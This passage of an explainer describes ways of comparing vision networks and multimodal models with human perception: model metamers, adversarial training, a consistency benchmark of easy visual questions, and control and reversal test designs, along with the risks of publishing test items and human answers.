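A second experiment used small photographs in ten categories. Of the seven networks, the best at predicting people's ratings was a hybrid that had learned both to label pictures and to estimate how likely a picture was. Adversarially trained networks came next. In both experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any network did.

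The number of pictures grows quickly with the number of networks and labels. Nine networks make 36 pairs, and two different digits can be assigned to each pair in 90 ways, which gives 3,240 possible pictures. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a single pair of networks would need 999,000. Researchers can test a sample instead, but the method still tends to miss mistakes that both networks make, because the program looks for pictures on which they disagree.

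Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, applied a similar idea to hearing. They created sounds for which an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one predicted different brain activity, then measured people's brain responses to them. The adversarially trained network's predictions were much better in every region tested, a difference that did not appear at all with natural sounds. The experiment measured brain activity, not recognition, but it also supports the idea that ordinary examples can hide differences between models.

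### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples show that networks respond to changes people do not notice, but a network can also ignore changes that are obvious to people. For example, if one stage of a network passed on only a picture's average brightness, no later stage could distinguish a photograph of a bird from a plain grey square with the same average.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) create pictures they call model metamers, after the colour-science term for physically different lights that look the same. They record a network's activity at one stage while it processes a photograph, then use a program to adjust random static until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage. The later stages depend only on this activity, so they match too, and the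 network gives the static the photograph's label.

A fooling image only has to produce a particular label, whereas a metamer has to reproduce the network's internal response to a real photograph. If the network ignores only the details that people ignore when they recognise things, people should be able to recognise its metamers. The researchers tested this by asking people which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to.

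In all ten networks the researchers tested first, people found metamers from later stages harder to recognise. By the last stages, they did little better than guessing, and many of the pictures looked like static. The results were much the same for networks that had learned without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Metamers from two speech-recognition networks sounded like noise.

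Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help, so the improvement came from choosing changes that fooled the network. However, among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. A network that resists small changes therefore does not necessarily ignore the same things as people.

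When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network had learned to ignore some things the task did not require it to ignore. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested a consequence of Feather and colleagues' conclusion by matching a picture to several networks' responses in turn. The resulting metamers were generally easier to recognise, as expected if much of the problem is specific to individual networks, but the method did not work for groups of transformers.

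Whether people recognise a metamer also depends on how researchers make it. Many different pictures can produce the same activity, and a search that starts from static will probably find one that still looks like static. When Feather and colleagues biased the search towards smoother pictures, people recognised more of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead searched for pictures that differed as much as possible from the original at a chosen stage but still produced a similar network response. For ordinary networks, people recognised these far more often than late-stage metamers.

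An unrecognisable metamer proves that a network treats some meaningless pictures like a photograph, but most of the pictures it treats this way could still be meaningful. The method also requires access to a network's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as GPT-6.

### Repeating and varying easy questions

Anyone who can send questions to a model can check whether it answers them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants with different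 wording, objects or layout.

The researchers tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly. A stricter score counts a family of four questions only if the model answers all of them correctly on each of four tries. By that standard, the same five averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

A model must give 16 correct answers in a row to pass a family, so even a low error rate could lower the strict score considerably. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61 per cent, of the families. The five models did much better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions about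 text.

Other tests found more severe visual weaknesses. Every model tested in *HumanSightBench* (2026), including GPT-6 Astra, failed on the same 61.8 per cent of the counting questions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models tested by July, solved 10.6 per cent.

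None of these figures estimates how often models fail on easy questions in general. For Humanity's First Exam, the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures to look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

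The strict score would also be hard for people. Someone who slipped at random on one answer in 100 would pass only 85 per cent of the families, slightly less than the average for the best five models, so a fair comparison would apply the same rule to people. People and models might still differ in their pattern of errors. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) argues that people tend either to solve a simple visual task almost perfectly or to fail it completely, while models often score somewhere in between.

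### Controls, reversals and unpublished questions

Repeating a question can reveal lapses, but it can't reveal that a model has memorised the answer or gives it by default, because the model will then answer the same way every time. To detect this, a tester has to change the picture in a way that should change the answer.

Suppose that a picture shows two glasses and the question is where the water reaches higher. In the original picture, the left glass has the higher water level and is also the wider glass. The table shows the answers that three kinds of model would give:

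| Version of the picture | Model that compares water levels | Model that says "left" from habit or memory | Model that picks the wider glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | left | left | left |
| Reversed: water levels swapped | right | left | left |
| Control: water levels equal | same | left | left |
| Irrelevant change: glass widths swapped | left | left | right |

The original picture cannot distinguish the three models. The reversed and control versions expose both faulty models, and the irrelevant change shows how they differ. The general rule is to test a system with the relevant feature present, removed and reversed, and to vary the irrelevant details separately. Watanabe followed the first part of this rule by using reversed and control drawings of illusions.

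A simple control for questions about pictures is to leave out the picture. When Kang and colleagues did this, the models' accuracy fell to between 49 and 60 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The models could therefore infer little from the wording of the questions, and most of their success must have depended on the pictures. Using more than one task also helps, as the repeating, spelling and counting tests for glitch tokens showed.

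These precautions work best while the questions are new. Once a test is public, its questions and answers, including the reversed and control versions, can end up in the training data of later models. A model could then learn the answers in all four rows of the table without comparing water levels. Kelly and colleagues have publicly released only about 20 per cent of their questions.

Keeping test questions secret has drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes, and anyone who tests a closed model still has to send the questions to the company that runs it. A program that generates new pictures for every test avoids both problems, but such a program is easier to write for drawings of lines and circles than for realistic scenes.

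Publishing people's answers creates a similar risk for error consistency. Kang and colleagues plan to release all 35,136 answers from their participants, which will let other researchers check and extend their work. A developer could also use them to train a model to make the same mistakes. Asking a model to imitate people does not seem to work. When the researchers told 12 models to predict what a person would answer under particular viewing conditions, such as after a brief glimpse, the models changed between 9 and 60 per cent of their answers but came no closer to people's actual answers. Training on the released answers might work, and a high κ would then show only that the model had learned which mistakes people make.
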